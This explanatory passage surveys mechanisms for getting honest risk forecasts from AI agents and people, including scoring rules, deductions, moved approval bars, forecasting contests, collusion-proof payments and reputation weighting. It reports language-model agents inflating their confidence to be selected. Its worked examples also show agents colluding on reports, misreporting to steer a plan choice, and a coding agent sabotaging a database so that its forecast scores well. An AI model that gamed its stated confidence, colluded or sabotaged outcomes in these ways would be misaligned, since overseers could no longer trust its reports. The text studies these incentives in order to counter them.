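A developer that loses its profit on every approved job and also pays a Brier charge has no reason to take part. The company can give it one by adding a flat payment, which doesn't affect the best report. At $1,000 per unit, the expected charge for an honest forecast is highest at a belief of 50%, where it is $250. With a flat payment of $250 per forecast, an honest developer never expects to pay the company on balance. But a developer that thinks the company will approve by default might still prefer to say nothing and keep its $50 profit. A payment of $300 removes that incentive. These payments are large compared with the profit, and Boutilier advises decision makers to consult experts whose interests are small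 or close to their own, or employees they can require to forecast.

The company also has to know what approval is worth to the agent. If it deducts $50 and the true value is $51, the remaining $1 is enough to make understating a risk by about 3 points worthwhile. If it deducts $51 and the true value is $50, the agent would rather not win approval and will overstate risks just below the threshold. Boutilier shows that when the decision maker knows each value to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or at most δ if the decision maker takes its estimates from the same point in every range. For scores like Brier's, the largest misreport grows with the square root of δ, so even a small error in the estimated value can allow a sizeable misreport. The damage is limited because misreports change the decision only when the true risk is close to the threshold, where the wrong choice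 loses the company little. For example, running a migration with a 13% risk costs the company only $300 more than postponing it.

### When agents compete for a place

A coordinator often has to choose among several agents' proposals. Zhou and colleagues propose the *Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism* for this case. It adds two terms to Boutilier's scheme, which makes four in total:

- **Deduction.** The agent gives back the benefit of selection, as in Boutilier's scheme.
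- **Pivot charge.** The agent pays for what its presence costs the others, measured by their reports.
- **Outcome credit.** A selected agent earns the value of its place if its proposal succeeds.
- **Proper score.** Every agent earns a Brier-based score for its report, whether the coordinator selects it or not.

Suppose three agents propose different ways of migrating the database, and the company will use one. Agent A reports a 90% chance of success, B believes its chance is 85%, and C reports 60%. The place has a value of 1, selection brings the agent a private benefit of 0.05, and the score is 1 minus the Brier loss. B will lose to A if it reports its true belief, but it can win by claiming 91%.

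| Part of B's expected payoff | B reports 85% | B reports 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection | 0 | 0.05 |
| Deduction | 0 | −0.05 |
| Pivot charge | 0 | −0.90 |
| Outcome credit | 0 | 0.85 |
| Proper score | 0.8725 | 0.8689 |
| Total | 0.8725 | 0.8189 |

The pivot charge is 0.90 because the company would have chosen A if B hadn't taken part. B's plan succeeds only 85% of the time, so B pays more for the place than it can expect to earn from it. A, reporting honestly, pays 0.85 for a place worth 0.90 to it. C never wins and pays no pivot charge. (If there were a second place worth 0.63, A would pay about 0.69 and B about 0.38, because each would be holding back the agents ranked below it.)

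The deduction and the score would have kept B honest on their own, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The two new terms increase B's loss from the false claim from 0.0036 to 0.0536, which matters when something else is slightly wrong. For example, if the coordinator overlooked the 0.05 benefit, B could profitably overtake a competitor up to 22 points ahead of it under Boutilier's scheme, but less than 5 points ahead under the new one. Near the cutoff, the score penalizes a false claim by the square of the gap between the agents, while the pivot charge and outcome credit penalize it by the gap itself.

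Instead of checking every outcome, the coordinator can audit each proposal with a fixed probability, such as 30%, including proposals it did not select, and divide the outcome credit and score by 0.3 so that their averages stay the same. Individual payments then vary widely. If A's plan succeeds, A receives about 6.6 when the coordinator audits it and nothing when it doesn't, and pays 0.85 either way. In two test settings with six agents each, auditing 10% of proposals made the variance of payments 15 and 30 times as large as auditing all of them, and in more than half of the rounds the coordinator audited nobody. The proof that agents will report honestly assumes they care only about their average payoff, so a cautious person might well report something other than her true estimate.

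### What language models did

In the experiment described earlier, Zhou and colleagues asked language models to restate their confidence when selection brought a payoff. They used 200 queries from AgentWebBench, a benchmark in which agents retrieve web documents. Six agents answered each query, and the coordinator selected two. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on the smaller Qwen3-4B, and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers also tested a payoff that combined selection with a Brier score. The last column covers agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection.

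| Payoff described | Change in confidence, compared with a neutral repeat | Share that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral repeat) | 0 | 0% |
| Selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection and a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The Brier score reduced the exaggeration by about two thirds, but half of the agents still crossed the threshold. Selection was worth 1 and the Brier score had a weight of 1, so by the threshold result an agent gained from any shift of less than 100 points. The models therefore exaggerated less than an agent that calculated its gains perfectly would have, and the score may have looked more effective than it would be against an agent that calculates them better.

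A further experiment supports this. The models now saw the competing reports and could call a tool that listed the expected payoff of every allowed report. The tool did not identify the best option, and the models still chose their own numbers. With a Brier score and no deduction, 75.3% crossed the cutoff.

| Scheme, with the payoff tool | Average distance from initial confidence | Share that crossed the cutoff | Queries with the same selection as under initial confidence |
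|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Deduction and Brier score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both schemes with a deduction nearly eliminated the distortion. Boutilier's simpler scheme reproduced the right selection more often, while the new one had slightly fewer crossings and a slightly lower Brier loss. But a model with the tool only had to find the largest number in a list, and it still missed the best report 6% of the time under the simpler scheme and 13% under the new one. The experiment without the tool included neither scheme, so we don't know whether models would report honestly after only reading a description of the deduction.

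The evidence for the new scheme's advantage comes from replays in which a program, not a model, chose the report with the highest payoff. With exact payoffs, all reports were honest under both schemes. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the payoffs, the report changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under Boutilier's scheme and 11.2% under the new one. Boutilier's scheme matched the new one only when they gave its score about eight times the weight, which would also make the payments much more variable.

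Misjudging the benefit of selection by 5% did more damage. The share of queries with exactly the right selection fell from 100% to 46.5% under the new scheme and to about 15% under Boutilier's. With selection worth 1, a 5% error leaves the agent a benefit of 0.05 from being selected, enough to offset the score it would lose through the 22-point shift calculated earlier.

The replays also show that agents with accurate beliefs can still gain by misreporting them. The DeepSeek agents had the most accurate initial confidence, with a Brier loss of 0.138 compared with more than 0.5 for the Qwen agents. Yet with a Brier score and no deduction, the reports that maximized their payoff differed from their initial confidence by 0.67 on average, compared with about 0.2 for the other agents. Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding from this that one model is more strategic than another, because the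 size of the shift depends on how far an agent's initial confidence is from the cutoff. In a second setting, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 faults in PostgreSQL databases and the coordinator forwarded two diagnoses. The share of successful diagnoses was 63% with only a Brier score and 91% with either kind of deduction.

These payoffs were only words in a prompt or numbers in a program, and no model gained or lost anything. The initial confidence used as a measure of belief was also rather unstable, since asking again without any incentive changed it by 0.185 on average. The guarantees also hold only if the agents don't collude, the proposals are fixed before the reports, and the coordinator knows and controls every benefit of being selected.

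### Moving the bar

A company that uses another firm's model may have no way to charge it for approval, because the model has no money and its training is finished. But the company can still choose which reports to approve, and Lovén and Tarkoma show how this can lead to the right decisions even though the agent keeps misreporting.

Suppose postponing a migration costs $2,000 and a failure costs $10,000, so the company should go ahead when the chance of success is at least 0.8. The Brier charge is still $1,000 per unit, but approval is worth only $10 to the agent. The ratio of prize to accuracy weight is then 0.01, and the largest shift that pays is √0.01, or 0.1. The company should therefore set its bar at

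0.8 + √0.01 = 0.9,

and approve only reports of at most a 10% risk. An agent that believes the risk is 19% will pay $8.10 in expected score to report 10% and win the $10. An agent that believes 21% would have to pay $12.10, so it reports 21% and the company postpones. An agent that believes 5% reports 5% and also gets approval. The company makes exactly the decisions it would make if it could read the agents' beliefs, even though every agent with a belief between 10% and 20% misreports.

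Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the *reserve report*. For any other strictly proper score, it is the report at which an agent at the break-even point would lose as much in expected score as approval is worth. The company doesn't need to know how many risky plans agents will propose, whereas a seller setting a reserve price at an auction has to estimate how much the bidders are likely to value the item.

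The disadvantage is that a report of 10% now stands for any risk from 10% to 20%, and no correction can recover the original beliefs. That doesn't matter if the company uses the number only for this decision, but it matters a good deal if an insurer uses it to set a premium or a coordinator averages it with other forecasts.

#### When the bar doesn't fit on the scale

The scheme works only if approval is worth no more to an agent at the break-even point than it would cost that agent to claim certain success. Under the Brier score, this means that

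prize ÷ accuracy weight ≤ (1 − break-even probability)².

With a break-even probability of 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.04, so the prize can be at most $40. With the company's original break-even probability of 0.9, the limit is $10. The $50 profit in the earlier example is five times that, so the bar would have to be set at a negative risk, which is impossible.

The company could then raise the Brier charge to more than $5,000 per unit. It could also switch to the log score, under which an agent that claims zero risk when its true risk is higher faces an infinite expected cost, so the company can always set a bar low enough to deter false reports. At $1,000 per unit of log score and a $50 prize, that bar would be a stated risk of about 3.1%. If the company can change neither the charge nor the score, it can approve one in five reports of zero risk at random. Claiming zero then earns an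 average prize of $10, and only agents with a true risk below 10% gain by doing so. The company runs no migrations that it should postpone, but it also turns away 80% of those it should run.

#### How steep the approval rule must be

A company that doesn't want to approve every plan at 10% and refuse every plan at 10.1% can make approval random, with a probability that rises as the stated risk falls. Lovén and Tarkoma work out how gradually that probability can change without causing wrong decisions. For any report, the chance of approval must be worth no more than the report would cost an agent at the break-even point. In the $10 example, a report of 15% costs that agent $2.50, so the company can approve such reports at most a quarter of the time, though it must always approve reports of 10%.

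The probability therefore has to rise quickly just before the bar. For the Brier score, the *critical slope* is 2 divided by the distance between the break-even point and the bar. In this example, it is 2/0.1 = 20. The company can raise the probability in a straight line from zero at a stated risk of 15% to one at 10%, but not over a wider range.

Suppose it does, and starts the rise at 20%. An agent that believes the risk is 21% now does best by reporting 16%, which costs it $2.50 and gives it a 40% chance of the $10 prize. An agent that believes the risk is 19% reports 14% and wins approval only 60% of the time. The company therefore makes mistakes in both directions. The loss from these mistakes is small if the slope is only slightly too low, because it grows with the cube of the shortfall. A slope 10% below the critical value causes roughly an eighth of the loss caused by a slope 20%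 below it.

The rule's approval probability also needs a sharp corner at the 10% bar. If it leveled off smoothly, an agent could report slightly more than 10%, improve its score noticeably, and lose almost no chance of approval.

### What the company has to know about the agent

Both remedies depend on how much the agent values approval compared with accuracy. Boutilier's deduction requires knowing the value of every possible decision, including any part that depends on the outcome, and a way to pay or charge the agent. Audited Pivot Scoring also requires a value for each place and a way to check proposals the coordinator did not select. Moving the bar requires only the ratio of prize to accuracy weight, the scoring rule and the company's own break-even point. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that when the moved bar fits on the scale, charging the agent for approval gives the company honest reports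 but no better decisions than moving the bar does.

The moved bar is also less sensitive to small errors in that ratio. Suppose approval is worth $10.50 to the agent in the last example, but the company thinks it is worth $10. With a deduction, the remaining 50 cents covers the cost of shifting the report by 2.2 points, so the company runs migrations with risks of up to 22.2%. With a moved bar, it runs those with risks of up to about 20.2%. The difference arises because an agent facing the deduction starts from an honest report, where the first few points of exaggeration cost almost nothing, while an agent at the break-even point under the moved bar has already shifted its report by 10 points, and each further point costs much more.

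Even a rough estimate of the ratio can be hard to get. A contract may state a developer's fee, but not how much a successful record would add to the developer's future sales or how much an engineer wants to avoid blame. For a trained model, the ratio depends on the rewards used in training, which the model's developer may know but its customers usually don't. Lovén and Tarkoma also treat each decision separately, although an agent has less to gain from approval now if it could lose the company's trust later.

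Moving the bar also works only if agents exaggerate. Suppose an agent honestly reports a 15% risk, because it has no stake in the decision or doesn't respond to one. The company refuses the plan and pays $2,000 to avoid an expected loss of $1,500. A deduction does no harm here if the agent would report honestly whatever it earned. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues without the payoff tool, about half of the agents that could have profited from crossing the cutoff did not. A company that set its bar for agents that always exaggerate would misjudge many of them.

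## Competition, collusion and influence over the outcome

Boutilier's deduction cancels what an agent gains from approval, but the agent can have other reasons to misreport. For example, it may care more about beating its rivals than about its own score, or it may be able to change the event it is forecasting.

### Prizes for the best forecaster

Suppose the company promises next year's work to whichever agent has the lowest Brier loss. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but each agent now cares only about coming first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that applies directly to a single migration. One agent believes the risk of failure is 20% and expects its rival to report 10%. If it reports 20%, it wins only if the migration fails, so it expects a 20% chance of winning. If it reports 9%, it wins if the migration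 succeeds, so it expects an 80% chance.

The best forecaster in a competition may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true probability of an event is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice could get an even chance of winning only by reporting 0% or 100%. Even when no forecaster is acting strategically, a developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score on a short test will tend to keep an extreme forecaster that got lucky.

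*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants both to score well and to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than she believes. She will then look overconfident even if her beliefs are well calibrated. Forecaster B's record, which was too extreme at both ends, could therefore result from competition rather than faulty beliefs. A coordinator who understands the exaggeration can correct for it.

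Real contestants do tailor their forecasts to win. In 2017, Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning contests, held one on American college basketball. According to Witkowski and colleagues, the winner said afterwards that he had modeled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize. The contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events, so having many events didn't remove the temptation to tailor forecasts.

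No fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty the only best strategy, because the rule has a limited number of possible results and the agents have infinitely many possible reports. Witkowski and colleagues therefore pick the winner by lottery. With n agents and one event, each agent's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (average Brier loss of the others − own Brier loss).

These chances always add up to 1, and each agent has the best chance of winning when it minimizes its expected Brier loss. In the two-agent example, an honest report of 20% now gives a 50.5% chance of winning, compared with 49.9% for a report of 9%.

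But the lottery barely favors the better forecaster. With n agents, no agent's chance of winning the lottery on a single event can exceed 2/n. For a series of independent events, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per event and give the prize to the agent that wins the most lotteries. That agent will almost certainly be the most accurate one if the series is long enough, but it may have to be very long. With 100 agents, a perfect forecaster whose 99 rivals are always certain and always wrong wins only 2% of the lotteries, and each rival wins nearly 1%.

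Frongillo and colleagues calculate how many events are enough. Say the company wants a 95% chance of choosing an agent whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best agent's. With 100 agents, their formulas guarantee this after about 444,000 events under the lottery, and after about 1,500 if everyone reports honestly and the best total score wins. (These are worst-case guarantees, and fewer events would often do.)

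They recover most of the difference by accepting reports that are only approximately honest. In their method, an agent's chance of winning rises smoothly with its total score, so a small change in one report can't decide the contest. An agent then lowers its chance of winning if its report is further than a chosen margin from its belief, whatever the others do. The number of events needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, as it does when everyone is honest. For a company choosing among many agents, this seems better than requiring exact honesty.

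### Staking money on forecasts

The lottery borrows its formula from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who pay each forecaster according to how far her score beats the average of the others. Without outside subsidies, the payments sum to zero, so nobody has to fund the scheme. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, extend the idea to forecasters who stake different amounts. With the Brier score, each one's profit is

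stake × (average Brier loss − own Brier loss),

where larger stakes count for more in the average. The table shows the three forecasts of the original migration, with invented stakes.

| Forecaster | Stake | Stated risk | Profit if it fails | Profit if it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | $100 | 5% | −$33.69 | +$8.81 |
| Reviewing model | $100 | 20% | −$7.44 | +$5.06 |
| Engineer | $200 | 40% | +$41.13 | −$13.88 |

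Nobody can lose more than their stake, and a truthful report maximizes each forecaster's expected profit. A forecaster's own loss enters the average, which weakens the incentive to be truthful. The engineer holds half the total stake, so misreporting costs her only half as much per dollar staked as it would cost someone with a tiny share.

Splitting a stake among several accounts that all make the same report does not change anyone's total. This matters for AI systems because a developer can create copies of an agent at almost no cost.

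The proof of honesty assumes that forecasters are indifferent to risk and fix their stakes before choosing their reports. Forecasters may also decline to take part. All three expect to profit, which is possible only because they disagree. An agent that sees others willing to bet against it might reasonably conclude that they know something it doesn't, and stay out. Lambert and colleagues reply that people do bet against each other in practice, partly because they are overconfident.

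The scheme can also reward someone who knows nothing about the migration. Suppose the agent reports 5% and the engineer reports 40%, and each stakes $100. A third participant who sees both reports can stake $100 on the average, 22.5%, and gain $2.04 whether or not the migration fails. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues) shows that such opportunities exist whenever participants disagree, and presents alternatives in which the organizer can keep this money as profit.

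### Agreeing on a number

Two agents can make the same kind of riskless gain by coordinating. One believes the risk is 20%, the other 40%, and the company charges each for its Brier loss. They agree to both report 30%.

| Reports | Joint loss if it fails | Joint loss if it works |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 |
| 30% and 30% | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |

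Together they save 0.02 whether the migration fails or works, because the squared error of the average of two different forecasts is always smaller than the average of their squared errors. The saving is half the square of the gap between their beliefs. They can split it equally, gaining 0.01 each, if the first agent pays the second 0.14 when the migration fails and the second pays the first 0.06 when it works.

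The average report is still 30%, so a company that only wants a simple average loses no information about the migration. But it can no longer see that the agents disagree, give more weight to the one it trusts, or find out which is more accurate. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, add that the agents don't need to know each other, because a hidden intermediary could collect their forecasts, submit the average for each of them, and keep the gain.

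Freeman and colleagues cite a 2011 proof by Chun and Shachter that every strictly proper scoring rule allows such collusion, so switching from one to another doesn't help. They also list several schemes that compare forecasters with one another as vulnerable. One is the wagering scheme of Lambert and colleagues, who had claimed that a group maximizes its expected total only if every member is honest.

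If there are only two agents, the company can pay each one the other's loss minus its own. The two payments always sum to zero, so the agents can't increase their combined pay by colluding. With three or more agents, two could still collude at the expense of a third.

#### Payments that depend on the sum

Freeman and colleagues make a group's total payment depend only on the sum of its reports. Let T be the sum of all n reports minus n/2, and let k be an even number. An agent that reports r receives

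Tᵏ + k(y − r)Tᵏ⁻¹,

where y is the outcome, as before. For any fixed reports by the others, this is a strictly proper score. With two agents and k = 2, their total is 2T after a failure and −2T after a success. Reports of 20% and 40% give T = −0.4, and so do two reports of 30%, so agreeing on the average gains nothing. If they change the sum instead, they gain in one outcome and lose in the other.

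With more agents, the protection holds only if k is large and all reports stay away from 0 and 1. For five agents reporting between 10% and 90%, k must exceed 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could then be as large as 10¹³. The company can divide every payment by a huge constant, but then agents whose average report is close to 50% would earn almost nothing, however accurate they were.

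They also propose paying every agent the score of the median report. No group can coordinate its reports to gain whichever outcome occurs, and no agent acting alone can expect to gain by misreporting. But an agent's report affects its pay only if it shifts the median, and accurate and inaccurate agents earn the same.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found a strictly proper scheme that rules out riskless collusion for any number of agents and any reports. It pays each agent for its own accuracy and charges it much more heavily for the accuracy of the others' average report, with a further adjustment that also depends only on the others' reports. However, agents can still raise their expected payoffs by misreporting together. If three agents all believe the risk is 50%, each can expect to earn 1.5 more (in units where a perfect forecast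 scores 1) if all three claim certain failure, because each then benefits from the others' inaccuracy. This gain isn't guaranteed, but agents that care only about their average payoff would still collude. Neyman and Roughgarden leave open whether any strictly proper scheme can prevent this too.

### Choosing between plans

A coordinator often asks for a forecast of each available plan and runs the plan with the lowest stated risk. It then learns only that plan's outcome, so it can't score the other forecasts.

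Suppose an agent believes that plan A has a 40% risk of failure and plan B a 90% risk, and the company scores its forecast for the chosen plan by Brier loss. If the agent reports both risks honestly, the company runs A and the agent's expected loss is 0.24. If it instead claims that A is certain to fail, the company runs B and the agent's expected loss is 0.09. The agent prefers B because B's failure is easier to predict, and its false claim about A is never checked because A is never run.

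Othman and Sandholm (2010) prove that no scoring rule that treats success and failure alike gives agents good incentives when the company picks the plan most likely to succeed. Winkler's asymmetric scores also fail. For example, under the quadratic version described earlier, a truthful agent expects no loss from a plan that is certain to fail.

Othman and Sandholm also show which smooth scores work. A simple one adds 1 to the agent's Brier loss for every failure. A truthful agent with belief q then expects to lose q(1 − q) + q, which increases as q goes from 0 to 1. In the example, the agent expects to lose 0.64 on A and 0.99 on B, so it wants the company to run A. It also reports A's risk truthfully, but it can report any risk for B that makes B look worse than A.

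This charge is equivalent to selling the agent shares in the plan. Each share pays 1 if the plan succeeds, and the price per share rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first two shares. An agent that believes the plan has a 60% chance of success keeps buying until the price reaches 0.60, at 1.2 shares, so its purchases reveal its belief. Because it owns part of the result, it wants the company to choose the best plan. All proper *decision scoring rules*, which reward an expert for both a recommendation and a forecast of its result, work by giving or selling the expert such shares.

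#### Choosing at random

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proves that the company can get honest forecasts for every plan only if it gives every plan some chance of being run. The company then divides the agent's loss by the probability with which it chose the plan it ran, as in the random audits described earlier.

For example, the company might run the plan with the lower stated risk 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time, multiplying the agent's Brier loss by 20 when it runs the other plan. The agent's expected total loss is then the sum of its expected losses on both plans, whichever plan its reports favor, so it can no longer gain by steering the choice.

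This requires the company to sometimes run a plan that it believes is worse. If a failure costs $10,000, a 5% chance of running B instead of A costs $250 on average. A smaller chance costs less but requires a larger multiplier, so the agent's payments vary more. The company must also carry out the worse plan whenever the draw selects it, which would be hard to justify if the plan could do serious harm.

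#### Several advisers

In a *decision market*, several agents trade on forecasts for each option, and the company uses the resulting prices to choose one. Othman and Sandholm found that when the company picks the option that looks most likely to succeed, an agent in such a market can always gain by exaggerating.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids this problem by making the advisers' scores sum to zero and having the company run the plan with the most favorable forecast from any adviser. Suppose two advisers share the beliefs above, and each one's penalty is its own Brier loss minus the other's. If both are honest, each expects a penalty of zero, and neither would gain if the company switched to the more predictable plan. If one claims that A is certain to fail, the other's honest forecast of a 40% chance of failure still gets A chosen, and the liar expects a penalty of 0.36. The company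 can therefore always pick the best plan without running bad ones at random. Like any zero-sum payment scheme, this depends on the advisers not making side deals.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The standard theory assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. A coding agent violates it. If the agent believes it has a 40% risk of breaking a database, it expects a Brier loss of 0.24 from an honest attempt, but it could report 100%, break the database on purpose and lose nothing. An extra penalty of 1 per failure removes this incentive, because the expected loss is then 1 for sabotage and 0.64 for an honest attempt.

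The report can also change the outcome because other people react to it. Suppose the company has its senior engineers help more with migrations that look promising, so that the actual risk is 10% plus 0.8 times the stated risk.

| Stated risk | Resulting risk | Expected Brier loss | With a charge of 1 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

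The only accurate report is 50%, and it has the worst expected Brier loss. Predicting certain success and predicting certain failure score equally well, although predicting failure leads to nine times as many failures. The extra penalty makes the agent predict success, the safer choice, but its report of zero risk is still wrong.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise shows that strictly proper scores can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructs a simple class of scores that avoids this in a model with audits. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a report a *fixed point* if it matches the expert's belief after the report has had its effect, as 50% does here. It shows that the report with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. For yes-or-no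 events, a score can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired if the report's influence is limited, but this is impossible with more than two possible outcomes.

The arch construction can produce such a score. The agent misreports because a more predictable event lowers its expected loss, so the arch should have a gentle slope compared with its curvature, as −e^(−20q) does. In the staffing example, this arch leads the agent to report 30%, and the actual risk is then 34%. Replacing 20 with 200 gives a report of 48% and a risk of 48.4%. But even with 20, the score gives the lowest thresholds about 485 million times as much weight as the highest, so it would hardly distinguish a 70% risk from a 90% one.

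A forecaster can also reach a fixed point if it ignores its own influence. Suppose a developer repeatedly adjusts a model so that it reports the failure rate its last report produced. Starting from 5%, its reports would rise to 14%, then 21%, and settle at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss this kind of stability as an alternative to maximizing the expected score. Here, though, the company would get accurate forecasts, but half its migrations would fail. The company would do better to stop assigning engineers according to the forecast.

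### Tests on AI systems

Most of these results are theorems about agents that maximize their expected payoff, and researchers have tested them much less on AI systems. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulates a decision market among learning agents that each hold part of the information needed for a choice. The agents learned to solve the problem together using feedback from strictly proper decision scoring rules. They were simple learners in an artificial task, not language models.

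The closest evidence for language models is the selection experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Its coordinator chose agents by their stated confidence, not their past scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether language models would exaggerate to win a forecasting contest. It also didn't test for collusion.

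## Reputation: weighting agents by their track record

Most of the schemes so far need a way to pay or charge agents for their forecasts. A coordinator without one can still use an agent's track record, or reputation, to decide how much weight to give its next report.

### Counting successes

The simplest reputation is a success rate. To stop one lucky job from producing a perfect score, the coordinator starts the count with a few imaginary results. If it starts with a successes and b failures, and the agent then succeeds in s of n real jobs, the reputation is

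(s + a) / (n + a + b).

This is usually called *beta reputation*, after the beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. If each agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, an agent whose first three migrations succeed has a reputation of 4/5, or 80%. An agent with 160 successes in 200 migrations has almost the same reputation, but based on far more results, so the coordinator should keep the counts as well as the rate.

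A success rate doesn't reflect what the agent forecast. An agent that accepts difficult jobs and correctly warns about them gets a worse reputation than one that accepts easy jobs and understates the risk. The rate can help a coordinator assign routine jobs, but it's a poor guide to whose risk report to believe.

### Weights from accumulated loss

A coordinator that cares about forecasts can base the reputation on their losses. It gives every agent a weight, and after each job multiplies that weight by

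e^(−η × loss),

where η, the *learning rate*, sets how strongly one result counts. It then divides all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. The table applies this to the original migration, with Brier losses, a learning rate of 2 and equal weights at the start.

| Forecaster | Stated risk | Weight before | Weight after a failure | Weight after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 5% | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
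| Reviewing model | 20% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Engineer | 40% | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

If the three forecasters later give the same reports for a similar migration, their weighted average will be 28% if the earlier migration failed and 20% if it succeeded, compared with 22% under equal weights. A failure changes the weights more because all three forecasters thought it was less likely than a success.

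This method limits the coordinator's *regret*, which is its total loss minus the total loss of whichever single agent turns out to have been best. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) cites a result for the Brier loss that limits regret by an amount that depends on the number of agents but not on the number of jobs. With three agents and a learning rate of ½, a coordinator that always uses the weighted average report will finish at most 2.2 units of Brier loss behind the best agent, however many jobs there are. (At a learning rate of 2, a similar guarantee requires a slightly different way of combining the reports.) For other bounded losses, or when the coordinator follows one agent at a time, regret can grow with the square root of the number of jobs, but the average regret per job still shrinks toward zero.

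The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, but only relative to the agents available. If all three forecast poorly, the coordinator may do no better than the best of them.

Exponential weights can also give useful forecasts almost no influence. After the 200 migrations in the earlier tables, the accurate forecaster A has a total Brier loss of 40, and B, who was too extreme, has 44.5. At a learning rate of 2, B's weight is about one eight-thousandth of A's. Yet B separated routine from difficult migrations just as well as A did. Weighting reduces the influence of B's forecasts but doesn't correct them for being too extreme.

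### Correcting stated confidence

*MARGIN*, by Joss Armstrong of the telecommunications company Ericsson, corrects the number instead. In the version dated 8 October 2026, it divides stated confidence into three bands (below a third, from one third to two thirds, and above) and keeps two running averages for each model in each band. After each answer, it updates the averages for the band in which the model's confidence fell:

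- accuracy ← 0.96 × accuracy + 0.04 × result
- average confidence ← 0.96 × average confidence + 0.04 × stated confidence

The result here is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the model next outputs a confidence in that band, the coordinator multiplies it by the ratio of accuracy to average confidence and caps the product at 1. A model that outputs 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time gets a factor of about 0.67, which turns its next 90% into 60%.

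Both averages start at the middle of the band, so a new model's factor is 1 and the coordinator uses its stated confidence unchanged. Suppose the coding agent always states 95% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time. After 25 migrations the corrected figure averages 85%, and after 100 it averages 80%. The corrected figure never fully settles, because each average effectively depends on only the last 25 or so results. The estimated accuracy has a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points, which is a lot for a company that wants to know whether a risk is above 10%.

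For bands with few results, the factor is a weighted average of the band's own ratio and the model's overall ratio. With n results in the band, the band's ratio has a weight of n/(n + 100), and the overall ratio has the rest. This makes the correction more stable, but errors that cancel out across bands take longer to correct. For example, B is right on average, so its overall ratio is 1. After 100 forecasts in each of two bands, *MARGIN* would raise B's 5% risk reports only to about 12.5%, when the actual failure rate is 20%.

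#### What the tests found

Armstrong replayed stored answers from 18 language models to three sets of programming problems and used automatic tests to decide which programs were correct. The models never saw their own records. On the hardest set, BigCodeBench, models that claimed more confidence tended to be less accurate. When one of two models was right and the other wrong, choosing the more confident one gave the right answer 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Correcting the models' stated confidence raised this to 63%.

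The coordinator chose a program for each problem by adding up the confidence behind each distinct answer. Correcting the confidence raised the share of right choices from 87.9% to 92.3% on MBPP, a set of basic problems, and from 13.9% to 27.9% on BigCodeBench, gains of 4.3 and 14.0 points. On HumanEval, the third set, the gain was 0.8 points and could have been due to chance. Without the correction, many choices were ties, which the coordinator broke using a fixed order of model names. With ties split evenly instead, the gains were 10.6, 12.8 and 8.8 points. All these gains are relative to uncorrected confidence, so they don't show that pooling 18 models beats using the strongest one.

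Armstrong also compared *MARGIN* with five other methods that learn from results as they arrive. Two track accuracy within ten narrower bands. Two use a model's overall accuracy on its last 200 answers, one to replace the model's stated confidence and the other to scale it. The fifth, online Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to the chance of being right. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in three tests. In two, the methods had already learned from one set of questions when a harder set arrived, and in the third they started with no record.

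| Method | HumanEval, then BigCodeBench | General-knowledge test (MMLU), then a harder version | BigCodeBench, no earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| *MARGIN* | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Online Platt scaling | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Ten bands, fading memory | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Ten bands, last 200 answers | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
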